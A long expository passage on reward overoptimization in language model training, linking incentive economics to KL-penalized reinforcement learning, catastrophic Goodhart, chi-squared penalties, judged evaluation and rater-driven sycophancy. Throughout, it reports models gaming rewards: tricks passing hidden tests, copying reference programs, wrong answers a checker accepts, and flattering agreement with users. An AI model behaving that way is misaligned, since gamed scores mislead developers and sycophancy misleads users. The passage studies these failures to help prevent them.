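Other studies often found little or no trade-off, and Hong and colleagues suggest that this is because somebody could see the unrewarded work. An earlier experiment in one of the same factories found no loss of quality on tasks where managers could observe it. When the *Journal of Public Economics* paid referees to submit their reports on time, the reports came sooner and the advice to the editor was just as good, but the referees wrote slightly shorter reports to the papers' authors, who did not know the referees' identities. An auto-glass company that paid by the windshield avoided the problem by making installers replace faulty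 work at their own expense.

Experiments in Kenya and India that paid teachers for results improved the rewarded measures without harming the unrewarded ones. The evidence in medicine is mixed. *How Financial and Reputational Incentives Can Be Used to Improve Medical Care* reports some evidence that a British program improved the care it paid for at the expense of conditions it left out. A program in Taiwan rewarded doctors for controlling diabetic patients' blood sugar and LDL cholesterol. *Examining the Long-term Spillover Effects of a Pay-for-Performance Program* found that triglycerides, another blood fat, improved too, although the program did not reward this. The study attributes this to doctors using the same procedures for all three.

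These results don't refute the theory, which predicts harm only when tasks compete. As *Investigating the Spillover Mechanisms of Payment Incentives* points out, new payments can take resources away from other patients, but they can also help those patients if the two kinds of care share staff, equipment or knowledge. Because the theory allows both outcomes, it is hard to test unless researchers establish beforehand whether the tasks compete.

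### The KL-penalized objective

If training maximizes reward alone, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. It would happen even with a perfect reward, because nothing in the objective favors variety. Researchers have seen text become less fluent and more repetitive in tasks such as translation, summarization and story writing.

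The usual remedy is to subtract a charge for moving away from a reference policy π₀, normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Training then maximizes

E[r(x)] − λ × KL(π‖π₀)

Here E[r(x)] is the average reward of the outputs x that the policy π produces, and λ is the charge for each nat of divergence. The policy that maximizes this objective is

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/λ) / Z

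The constant Z is the sum of π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/λ) over all outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

A short proof starts by rearranging this formula to give the reward:

r(x) = λ log Z + λ log(π*(x)/π₀(x))

The KL penalty is λ times the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)). After substituting the reward into the objective, the terms with π₀ cancel and leave

λ log Z − λ × KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for models that take a series of steps.

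Under this formula, training multiplies the odds between any two answers by exp(difference in reward/λ). Suppose the reference policy uses a trick in 1 answer in 1,000, and the trick earns 3 points more than the other answers, which all earn the same.

| λ | Odds of the trick multiplied by | Share of answers that use it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 20 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 403 | 29% |
| 0.25 | about 163,000 | 99.4% |

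Halving λ squares the multiplier on a trick's odds, so the trick can go from rare to nearly universal over a small range of λ. Without a penalty, the odds can grow without limit, as with the trick that passed hidden tests in an earlier example. Only the ratio of reward to λ matters, so a λ of 1 means little unless we know the scale of the reward.

### The penalty as Bayesian inference

Korbak and colleagues showed that this solution is an instance of Bayes' rule for updating beliefs on new evidence. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r(x)/λ) is the strength of the evidence for each output x, and the best policy is the updated belief.

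Their example concerns offensive text. Suppose a model's replies to an angry customer are polite 60 percent of the time and blunt 40 percent of the time. A classifier estimates that a polite reply has a 90 percent chance of being inoffensive and a blunt one a 30 percent chance. If the reward is the logarithm of that chance and λ is 1, the best policy is polite with probability 0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3), or 82 percent, which is the chance that an inoffensive reply is polite.

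With λ at 0.5, the share of polite replies rises to 93 percent, as if two independent judges had both found the reply inoffensive. With λ at 2, it is only 72 percent. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the same effect, in which a strong penalty keeps the update small and a very weak one amounts to treating the reward as nearly certain.

On this account, the penalty preserves variety because answers with equal rewards keep their relative frequencies. A model that wrote ten equally good stories equally often will continue to do so. The account also distinguishes between two mistakes a developer can make, choosing the wrong target distribution and failing to reach the right one.

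But Bayes' rule does not correct bad evidence. If a reward model overrates long answers, the updated policy will give them too much probability. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their account gives little guidance on choosing settings such as λ.

### The normal case

Researchers had found that average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training, which the Bayesian account also did not yet explain. A simple case reproduces the pattern.

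Suppose the reward of an answer is its true value plus an error. Among the reference policy's answers, value and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The probability density of a true value v is then proportional to exp(−v²/2). The penalized solution multiplies it by exp(v/λ), and the exponents add up to

−v²/2 + v/λ = −½(v − 1/λ)² + 1/(2λ²)

The last term is a constant, so the new distribution is still normal with variance 1, but its mean is 1/λ. The same calculation applies to the error. Shifting either distribution by m produces a KL divergence of m²/2 nats, so the two shifts together produce 1/λ² nats.

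| λ | Rise in true value | Rise in error | Rise in reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The reward rises by exactly twice the square root of the divergence. Half of every gain is real, as in the earlier case of choosing high scores that contain random noise. Changing the penalty weight λ does not alter that share, so a stronger penalty reduces the error only by reducing the true gain by the same amount. Increasing the real share requires a more accurate reward.

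Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a more general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If true value and error are independent, true value has no upper limit, and extreme values of both are rare enough, then the policy's average true value grows without limit as the KL penalty's weight λ approaches zero, so the weakest penalty is best. They add that independence probably does not hold for real reward models. The next section covers errors that are often extreme.

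### Distance is not effort

The reference policy corresponds to the teacher's unpaid motivation, since it determines what the model does when the reward has no influence. It includes good habits that the reward may not measure, such as writing grammatically. The incentive's strength is 1/λ, so as λ grows, the policy returns to those habits.

Weakening the bonus changes how the teacher divides her effort. With no bonus, she puts half of it into creative thinking, and with a bonus of 1, she puts in none. In the normal case, changing λ does not change the mix of real and false gains, because value and error do not compete.

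An unrewarded quality competes with the rewarded one when it tends to be worse in answers that score well. Suppose the reward measures only clarity, and the reference policy's clearer answers tend to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.5. If both qualities are normally distributed with variance 1, the penalized solution raises clarity by 1/λ and lowers accuracy by 0.5/λ. If accuracy is worth as much as clarity, the developer gains 0.5/λ and should make λ as small as possible. If accuracy is worth three times as much, she loses 0.5/λ and should not use this reward.

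No intermediate λ is best in either case, whereas the school did best with an intermediate bonus. Effort is a real burden to the teacher, and each further unit is harder for her than the last. The KL penalty burdens nobody, and developers add it only to steer training. An intermediate λ is best only if each further nat of divergence adds less true value than the last or starts to reduce it, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, where the gold score peaked and then fell.

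The two methods also discourage different behavior. Gaming is often easier for a person than honest work, and weak pay makes it less worthwhile. The KL penalty depends only on how often the reference policy would have given an answer, not on how hard the answer is to produce. If a brilliant proof and a crude trick each appear once in 1,000 attempts, raising either to the same frequency incurs the same penalty.

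The KL penalty does less to discourage a bad habit that is already fairly common, such as the habit of answering in lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found. If the reference policy wrote lists 8 percent of the time, raising the share to half would require a KL divergence of at least 0.6 nats. Raising a 1-in-1,000 trick to the same share would require at least 2.8 nats. The penalty is therefore a better defense against strange outputs than against a familiar fault like padding.

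There is little evidence that the penalty does more than slow training. Gao and colleagues found that it had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that, at the same KL divergence, a policy trained with an explicit penalty earned more proxy reward than one trained without it, but no more true reward. It also notes that the usual training algorithm already limits how far the policy moves at each step, so an explicit penalty may add little.

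A strong penalty, like a flat wage, has a drawback. In the ensemble experiment with a synthetic judge, the penalty that prevented overoptimization of a single reward model also lowered the final gold score. Developers often adjust λ during training to hold the divergence near a target, but they need a trusted measure of quality to choose that target well.

### Rules and separate jobs

Holmstrom and Milgrom also pointed out that an employer who cannot reward the right work can forbid the alternatives. Many offices ban personal phone calls, for instance, because a ban is easier to enforce than a limit of 2 percent of working time. In their model, employers should impose more such rules where performance is hard to measure and pay is therefore only weakly tied to it. They thought this might explain the rigid rules of bureaucracies.

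Korbak and colleagues describe a close equivalent for language models. A developer who wants a chatbot never to curse can set the probability of every text with a curse to zero and leave the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged. If 5 percent of the reference policy's texts contain curses, the new policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.05 nats, and the developer does not have to choose λ. The rule works only if the developer can recognize the forbidden behavior reliably. This is easy for curses, which can be listed, but recognizing misleading answers requires a judge that can identify them.

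Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommended grouping tasks into jobs by how easily the tasks can be measured. One employee would do the easily measured tasks for strong performance pay, and another would do the rest for a steadier wage, so nobody would neglect unmeasured work to earn a bonus. Tasks can't be separated this way when one person has to do them at the same time, as when a factory worker controls both how fast and how well a product is made.

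Developers could similarly use a strong incentive for mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and a weak one for open-ended writing. In a single model the separation would be incomplete, because both kinds of training change the same parameters and habits learned on one task can affect the other. Training two models would separate the tasks fully, but it would require a second training run and a way to decide which model should handle a request that involves both.

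## When the KL penalty fails

A KL penalty grows as a policy makes some outputs more likely than the reference policy does, and it is the same whether those outputs receive a reward of 2 or 2 million. When a reward contains rare but enormous errors, a policy can therefore raise its average reward a great deal by producing an overrated output once in a thousand attempts, with almost no increase in KL divergence. The penalty can also fail without such errors, if small changes add up or the reference policy already games the reward.

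### Heavy-tailed rewards

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Human height is light-tailed, since nobody is ten times as tall as average, while financial returns are heavy-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues consider a reference policy whose outputs have a heavy-tailed reward with a finite average. They prove that no matter how high the reward target or how small the limit on KL divergence, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit. The theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, which is true of an ordinary reward model, but it does not require the error to be independent of the true value.

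The proof constructs the policy by choosing a high threshold t, raising the combined probability of all outputs with reward above t to c/t, and scaling down the probabilities of the rest. Since each output above the threshold has a reward of at least t, together they contribute at least c to the average reward. As t rises, c/t shrinks and the divergence falls toward zero.

For example, suppose the chance of a reward of at least M is M⁻². The average reward is then 2, and one output in a trillion earns a million or more. A policy that produces such outputs with probability 0.001 gains at least about 1,000. The actual gain is about 2,000, because rewards above the threshold average two million. The KL divergence is

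0.001 × log(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × log(0.999) ≈ 0.02 nats

If the reward is normally distributed, a KL divergence of 0.02 nats allows a gain of at most √(2 × 0.02), or 0.2 standard deviations, but each policy in the table gains about 2,000.

| Threshold t | Share of outputs above it | KL divergence (nats) | Largest gain for a normal reward (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
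| 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.17 | 0.6 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 0.00003 | 0.007 |

Raising λ does not solve the problem. Even with λ at 1,000, the policy in the third row gains 2,000 with a penalty of about 20, and a higher threshold makes the penalty smaller. In the formula for the best penalized policy, the constant Z is infinite for every λ, so no best policy exists.

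The other 999 outputs in every 1,000 are as good as before. If true value is light-tailed, its average can hardly change when the KL divergence is this small. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome, in which the reward grows without limit but the outputs are no better than the reference policy's, catastrophic Goodhart.

Other optimization methods have the same weakness. Kwa and colleagues consider a developer who keeps only outputs above a reward threshold. They show that if the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value returns to the reference level as the threshold rises. In a similar model by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, safely picking the top 1 percent of options would require a correlation of about 0.99995 between measure and goal.

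The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Training can only reinforce outputs that the policy produces, and the policy is very unlikely to produce an output with a probability of one in a trillion. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would grow together, which might also raise true value. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target, because the policy's rare hacks can then become more extreme if its ordinary answers fall back toward the reference policy's quality.

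### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a small one built on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. On random text, the small model's scores roughly followed a normal distribution, but it was unclear whether Starling's did. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts generated by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat were close to normal. This test is more relevant because a chatbot is a more realistic reference policy than random text.

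Random samples rarely include the most extreme outputs, so the researchers also used a search program to find texts with high Starling scores. The best text scored about 2.2, compared with 0.3 for the chatbot's usual output. But the chatbot was so unlikely to write this text that producing it 1 percent of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats and would raise the average reward by about 0.02.

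These results are consistent with light tails, but the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. Rewards from other sources may also have different tails. A trading program rewarded with its profits has a heavy-tailed reward because financial returns are heavy-tailed. Its developers could bound the reward, but then a ruinous loss might be penalized no more than a large one. The reward from a pass-or-fail test of a computer program is already bounded, so this theorem does not apply to it.

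Light tails don't guarantee success either, because the favorable result in the previous section also assumed that the error is independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which it is not. In a version of that example, true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2 to answers within 1 standard deviation of average. Keeping the answers that score at least 1 gives an average true value of 0.74. Keeping only those that score at least 3 lowers the average to 0.34, because nearly all of them are ordinary answers with large positive errors.

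Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence of this kind explains the falling gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments. They also think OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

### The penalty in the proxy–gold experiment

Gao and colleagues tested KL penalties of several strengths on a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. The penalty acted much like stopping early. At a given KL divergence, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them, so a developer who could see only the proxy score would have been more misled. Gao and colleagues therefore used no KL penalty in their other runs.

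They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. Their learning algorithm already limits the size of each step, and this limit seemed to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, though they did not know why.

Dai and colleagues attribute the penalty's weakness to a mismatch in shape. A limit on KL divergence is like a circle around the reference policy, while the answers that a reward model can score reliably form an irregular region that depends on its training data. A small circle leaves out good answers that the model could have scored reliably, and a large one includes answers that it can't. In their experiment, KL penalties of several strengths failed closer to the reference policy than a method that estimates the reliable region directly. They were testing their own method and used a synthetic judge, so the size of the method's advantage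 is uncertain.

The penalty helped in other experiments. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that policies usually improved only modestly without regularization, while a KL penalty worked fairly well. Penalizing steep gradients, which favors solutions that small parameter changes barely affect, worked better in most cases, especially with weak reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, a cautious ensemble of reward models only reduced a decline, but adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

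These findings are compatible with those of Gao and colleagues. The ensemble experiment compared policies after a fixed 3,000 training steps, when an unpenalized policy may already be past its peak, so anything that acts like early stopping looks useful. Gao and colleagues compared policies at the same divergence, where stopping early gives no advantage. A penalty can still prevent a bad result when nobody is monitoring training to decide when to stop.

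### Small changes that add up

A KL penalty may also measure the wrong distance. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies policies that act repeatedly, where each action affects the situation the policy faces next. The usual penalty compares the new policy's choices with the reference policy's at each step. In a simulation of diabetic patients, the true reward was the patients' health, but the proxy favored spending less on insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the reference policy's choices but pushed glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

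Suppose the reference policy's doses have a standard deviation of 1 unit, and training lowers the average dose by 0.2 units. The divergence is 0.2²/2, or 0.02 nats per dose. After 100 doses, the total is 20 units too low on average, twice its standard deviation. After 1,000 doses, it is 200 units too low, more than six times its standard deviation, but the average divergence per dose is still 0.02 nats.

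Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compared how often each policy reaches each state and takes each action there, using a second network trained to tell the two policies' behavior apart. They also replaced KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which takes the ratio of an event's new probability to its old one, averages it over the new policy's behavior, and subtracts 1. It rises much faster than KL divergence when a rare event becomes common. If a trick goes from 1 in 1,000 outputs to half of them, the chi-squared divergence is about 249 and the KL divergence is 2.8 nats. For a habit that goes from 8 percent of outputs to half, the figures are 2.4 and 0.6. The heavy-tailed policy with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about a million.

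They prove a guarantee for any proxy that has a correlation of r with the true reward under the reference policy:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are in standard deviations. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If the same proxy gain requires a divergence of 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may fall. The guarantee holds only when the standard deviation is finite, so it doesn't cover the M⁻² example.

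Laidlaw and colleagues tested each penalty at its best strength. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions only | KL, states and actions | Chi-squared, states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.7 | −11.2 |
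| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes in a simple grid | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 16.9 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. For insulin, a KL penalty on actions left patients no better off than under the reference policy, while a KL penalty on states and actions made the true reward a third less negative. Replacing the latter with a chi-squared penalty added little for insulin but helped much more in the grid.

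The chatbot experiment is the closest to ordinary language model training, and it shows almost no difference between the penalties. The 0.1-point advantage of chi-squared is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues treat each chatbot answer as a single action, so comparing states adds nothing, but they expect it to matter more for models that use tools or hold long conversations. They chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward, which a developer would not normally have.

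### A reference policy that already games

Staying close to the reference policy helps only if the reference policy behaves well. If a program marks answers as right or wrong, every accepted answer earns the same reward. The best penalized policy therefore multiplies the probabilities of all accepted answers by the same factor, including wrong answers that the program accepts. Suppose 40 percent of the reference policy's answers are correct, 10 percent are wrong but accepted, and the rest are rejected. One in five accepted answers is then wrong, and the penalized policy keeps that proportion.

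| λ | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 58% | 15% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 18% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 79% | 20% | 1% |

In every row, a fifth of the accepted answers are wrong. No choice of λ can change that share.

Li, Pandey and Chen (*Wrong the Same Way*, 2026) tested how far training without a KL penalty departs from this result. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, with a checker that also accepted one particular wrong answer to each. Before training, about 13 percent of the model's accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training cut the share to 2.5 percent. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the share averaged 16 percent, though it ranged from 2 to 56 percent across ten runs. With training steps three times as large, the share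 rose by about 60 percentage points.

The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so a wrong answer that the checks for most problems reject becomes less likely on all of them. If every check accepts the answer, training does not make it less likely. A policy that reached the penalized optimum would have kept the share at 13 percent, which is worse than training without a penalty in the first case and better in the last.

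Improving the reference policy is sometimes a better remedy than strengthening the penalty. *Kevin* (2025) describes training a model to write fast programs for graphics processors. Early, smaller models often copied the existing reference program because they could rarely earn a reward honestly. The developers switched to a more capable starting model and gave no reward to answers that used forbidden functions. If a model succeeds honestly 0.1 percent of the time and by a trick 1 percent of the time, about 91 percent of its rewarded outputs are tricks. If a better model succeeds honestly 20 percent of the time and by the trick just as often as before, the share falls to about 5 percent.

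### Penalties in reasoning and coding models

KL penalties seem to be more common with some rewards than others. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes them as commonly used to stabilize training, keep text fluent and reduce reward hacking. But Li and colleagues say that training with automatically checked answers, as in mathematics and coding, often uses little or no KL penalty, though they don't give figures.

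Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, used a KL penalty in reinforcement learning to preserve a reference persona, a way of behaving that a particular prompt brings out in the model. Reward hacking fell from 42–55 percent to at most 0.2 percent under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. This is one result, from the researchers who proposed the method.

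### Choosing λ

None of this supports a standard value for λ. For instance, the weights of 0.01 and 0.2 in the ensemble experiment depend on the scale of its rewards.

The amount of preference data gives a rough limit on how much divergence is useful. Aouad and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, the gain is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

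Here K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a response from the comparisons would be a suitable answer to a new prompt. If p is 0.01, the limit stops rising at about 2.6 nats for 600 comparisons and 8.7 nats for 300,000. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted scaling with best-of-n selection and by reweighting sampled answers. Reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence for the same gain, so these figures cannot be used directly as its KL target.

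Laidlaw and colleagues penalize the square root of the chi-squared divergence, and they derive how strong this penalty should be. The strength is the standard deviation of the proxy reward times √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the reference policy. A developer could estimate r by having trusted judges score a sample of the reference policy's outputs. With r = 0.6, the strength is 0.8 standard deviations, and with r = 0.99 it is 0.14. They had less theoretical guidance for KL penalties, so they had to try a wider range of values.

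Before tuning λ, a developer should look for extreme rewards, cap them if this does not distort the goal, and check how often the reference policy already games the reward. The developer should then train with several values of λ and plot a trusted measure of quality against KL divergence for each. If the curves coincide, as they did for Gao and colleagues, λ only determines where along the curve training stops, and the developer can choose a value that stops it near peak quality. Raising that peak then requires a better reward or reference policy.

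## Human judgment as the safeguard: inspection, appraisal and human raters

Choosing a KL penalty well requires a trusted measure of quality, and when no program can check the work, that measure is usually human judgment. Campbell wanted to check the numbers against qualitative accounts, and Bevan and Hood wanted inspectors to visit hospitals. But once a judge's rating decides pay or training, it too is an indicator that people and models can learn to raise.

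A human judge can notice what no indicator covers and can discount a number that somebody has gamed. Thomas and Uminsky describe essay-grading software that gave students in mainland China higher marks than expert human graders did, possibly because the students had memorized passages full of sophisticated words. They also note that some American teachers and principals altered pupils' test scores. When those pupils' scores fell the next year under an honest teacher, that teacher seemed to have made them worse, and some teachers lost their jobs after such a drop. A principal who suspected the earlier scores could have ignored the drop.

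### The employer's promise to judge fairly

*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, working paper 1993, journal publication 1994) opens with firms that relied on numbers alone. Managers at the food company Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose, so they shifted the timing of shipments and paid for services in advance. Sears paid its mechanics according to the profit on repairs, and they talked customers into repairs they did not need. Investment banks can measure a trader's results every day, yet they still base much of the trader's pay on a superior's opinion.

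A court can enforce a bonus that depends on a formula, but not one that depends on the employer's opinion of the work. The employer can therefore save money by claiming that the work was poor, and a worker who expects this will not work for the bonus. The promise of a bonus is credible only if the employer would lose more in future profit by breaking it than the bonus costs today.

In the economists' model, a worker chooses an effort *a*, which is the probability of making a contribution worth 1 to the firm. The effort costs the worker γa². Both sides can see the contribution, but neither can prove it in court. The firm can also pay for an objective result, which the worker achieves with probability μa. The factor μ averages 1 but varies from day to day, and only the worker knows it in advance. When μ is high, a little effort raises the number a lot, and when μ is near zero, good work hardly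 affects it. If the firm pays *b* for the judged contribution and β for the objective result, the worker chooses

a = (b + μβ)/(2γ)

A bonus *b* of 1 would produce the ideal effort every day, but the firm may be unable to credibly promise that much. The table gives the best contract for one of the paper's cases, where γ is 3, the firm discounts future profit at 8 percent a period, and the worker could earn 0.02 elsewhere. A higher variance of μ means a worse performance measure.

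| Variance of μ | Bonus for judged contribution (b) | Bonus for the objective result (β) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.05 |

In the first row, a fairly good number rules out bonuses based on judgment. A firm that broke its promise could still make a profit by paying for the number, so it has little to lose, and the worker knows this. In the last row, the number is too poor to support a profitable business alone, but it still helps a little by making the relationship more valuable and the promise therefore more credible. Without any number, the largest credible bonus would be 0.69. At a discount rate of 9 percent, the two kinds of pay can sometimes work together even when neither would work alone.

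Baker and colleagues also model a supervisor who discounts a number that was too easy to raise. If the supervisor learns μ, a measure of how easy the number was to raise, after the work is done, the firm can set the total bonus at 1/μ. This halves the bonus on a day when the number was twice as easy to raise as usual. The scheme would remove the distortion completely, but it requires the largest bonuses on days when μ was low, and those are the bonuses the firm is most tempted not to pay.

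Their evidence comes from case studies that fit the theory but don't test it. Workers at Lincoln Electric, which makes welding equipment, earned about half their pay from piece rates and the other half from a yearly bonus based on a supervisor's rating of qualities such as dependability and cooperation. The bonuses came to about twice the company's profit after tax, so management would have been strongly tempted to cut them. The company's president said in 1975 that the system would fail if employees stopped believing that management was honest and impartial.

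Training a policy does not depend on trust, because the learning algorithm applies whatever score the judge gives. Developers can therefore reward judged quality without first building a reputation for fairness. However, the policy may still learn to produce output that impresses the judge rather than output that is better.

### Pleasing the supervisor

In *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, Milgrom (1988) argued that employees waste valuable time trying to influence managers who have discretion. He concluded that organizations should limit discretion, especially over decisions that matter greatly to employees but little to the organization.

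Supervisors have preferences of their own as well. They tend to be lenient, and one 1992 review found that 60 to 70 percent of employees were in the top two of five rating categories. Prendergast and Topel (1996), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, model a supervisor who likes some subordinates and dislikes others. The firm compares each report with its own information and fines the supervisor for any gap. The supervisor then distorts the report by

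ητ/λ

where η is how much the supervisor values an extra dollar in the subordinate's pocket, τ is how much the report affects pay, and λ is the size of the fine. Doubling the effect on pay doubles the distortion. The stakes corrupt the judgment here even if the subordinate does nothing to influence it.

Firms can respond by weakening incentives and relying more on facts that nobody can distort, such as seniority. If workers do not mind risk, the best scheme in the model uses the supervisor's report only to assign people to jobs, not to set pay. Neal's proposal for separate school tests follows the same principle.

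Fining supervisors also has a drawback. A supervisor who expects the report to be compared with management's information will move it closer to what everyone expected. If differences in talent and errors of observation have equal variance, the report shows only half of any departure from expected performance. Favoritism is not always bad for the firm in this model, because supervisors enjoy power over their subordinates, and a firm that can charge them for it, for instance through lower pay, may gain more than it loses.

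*Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (de Janvry, He and colleagues, 2023) reports a large experiment that measured how much employees try to please their evaluators. The participants were 3,785 college graduates whom two Chinese provinces employed in rural townships on two-year contracts. Each graduate had two supervisors, and the researchers randomly chose one whose evaluation would help decide whether the graduate got a permanent job. They told some graduates at the start of the year which supervisor it would be, and others only at the end. They did not tell the supervisors in either case.

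VoxDev's *Subjective evaluation and bureaucratic performance* (2022), a summary of an earlier version by the same researchers, reports that when graduates knew which supervisor was evaluating them, that supervisor rated them 0.22 points higher on a seven-point scale than the other one did, compared with a difference of 0.02 when they did not know. Colleagues rated the work of graduates who did not know their evaluator at 5.34 and that of graduates who did at 5.12. The graduates who did not know also earned 2.4 percent more a month, partly because some duties, such as overtime and night shifts, carried extra pay.

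Graduates who knew their evaluator put more effort into the tasks that evaluator assigned. The evidence for flattery and personal favors is only suggestive, because de Janvry and colleagues could not observe them directly. The design also cannot detect behavior that impressed both supervisors without being useful, because such behavior would leave no gap between their ratings.

This is the closest field evidence for Ederer and colleagues' argument that people hedge when they don't know what will count. Baker and colleagues had suggested something similar, citing universities, where committees decide on tenure and candidates often don't know who evaluated them. A model in training doesn't hedge, so rotating its raters helps only where it averages out individual tastes.

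### School inspection in England

Ofsted, England's school inspectorate, sends inspectors to watch lessons, talk to staff and pupils, and look at results. In the 1990s schools had weeks to prepare. *Do school inspections improve school quality?* (Rosenthal, 2004) found that exam results were slightly worse in the year of an inspection, and one likely reason is the time teachers spent preparing. Ofsted cut the notice to about two days in 2005 and later to the afternoon before. Many schools responded by staying ready all year, and some paid consultants to carry out mock inspections, which teachers call "mocksteds".

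Some good evidence nevertheless supports short-notice inspection. Hussain (2015), in *Subjective Performance Evaluation in the Public Sector*, found that inspectors' ratings helped distinguish more effective schools from less effective ones, even after he accounted for the schools' other recorded characteristics. He also compared primary schools that failed an inspection early in the school year with schools that failed after that year's national tests. Failing early led to higher test scores, and he found no sign that the schools had gamed the tests. He attributes this to the inspectors having seen what went on in the classroom.

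Ofsted reduced each inspection to one of four overall grades: outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. That grade affected the school's reputation and its head's career, much as star ratings did for hospitals. In January 2023 Ruth Perry, a head teacher in Reading, took her own life after inspectors had judged her school inadequate. A coroner later found that the inspection had contributed to her death.

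In September 2024 the government dropped the overall grade for state schools. At first inspectors kept the separate grades for education, behavior, personal development and leadership. In November 2025 Ofsted replaced these with report cards, which grade more areas, including inclusion and attendance, on a five-point scale from "urgent improvement" to "exceptional". Inspectors judge safeguarding as either met or not met.

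A report card keeps more of what the inspectors learned, and no single word decides a school's standing. But parents, newspapers and officials can still combine the grades into their own ranking, so they, rather than the inspectorate, now face Ridgway's question about weights. It is also unclear whether schools will now prepare for each graded area separately. It will be hard to tell whether the reform improved schools because, like the four-hour hospital target, it applied across the country at once.

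### Raters as the source of the reward

An inspector checks figures that somebody else produced, but with language models, human raters' choices train the reward model, and researchers then often ask similar raters whether training has worked. If raters like something for a bad reason, the reward model learns to score it highly, the policy produces more of it, and the final ratings go up. The reward model and the final ratings then agree because both reflect the same error.

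Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analyzed raters' existing comparisons of answers and found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's stated views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistake over a correct one. Length and style also matter, as Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments showed with long summaries and list-filled answers.

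The KL-penalized solution shows how a slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 55 percent of the time. The reward model learns a difference of log(0.55/0.45), or 0.2 points. If half the reference policy's answers are agreeable, the trained policy's share depends on λ:

| λ | Share of agreeable answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
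| 0.2 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 98% |

No rater wanted a model that agreed with people 98 percent of the time. Raters compared only two answers at a time and were never asked how often a model should agree.

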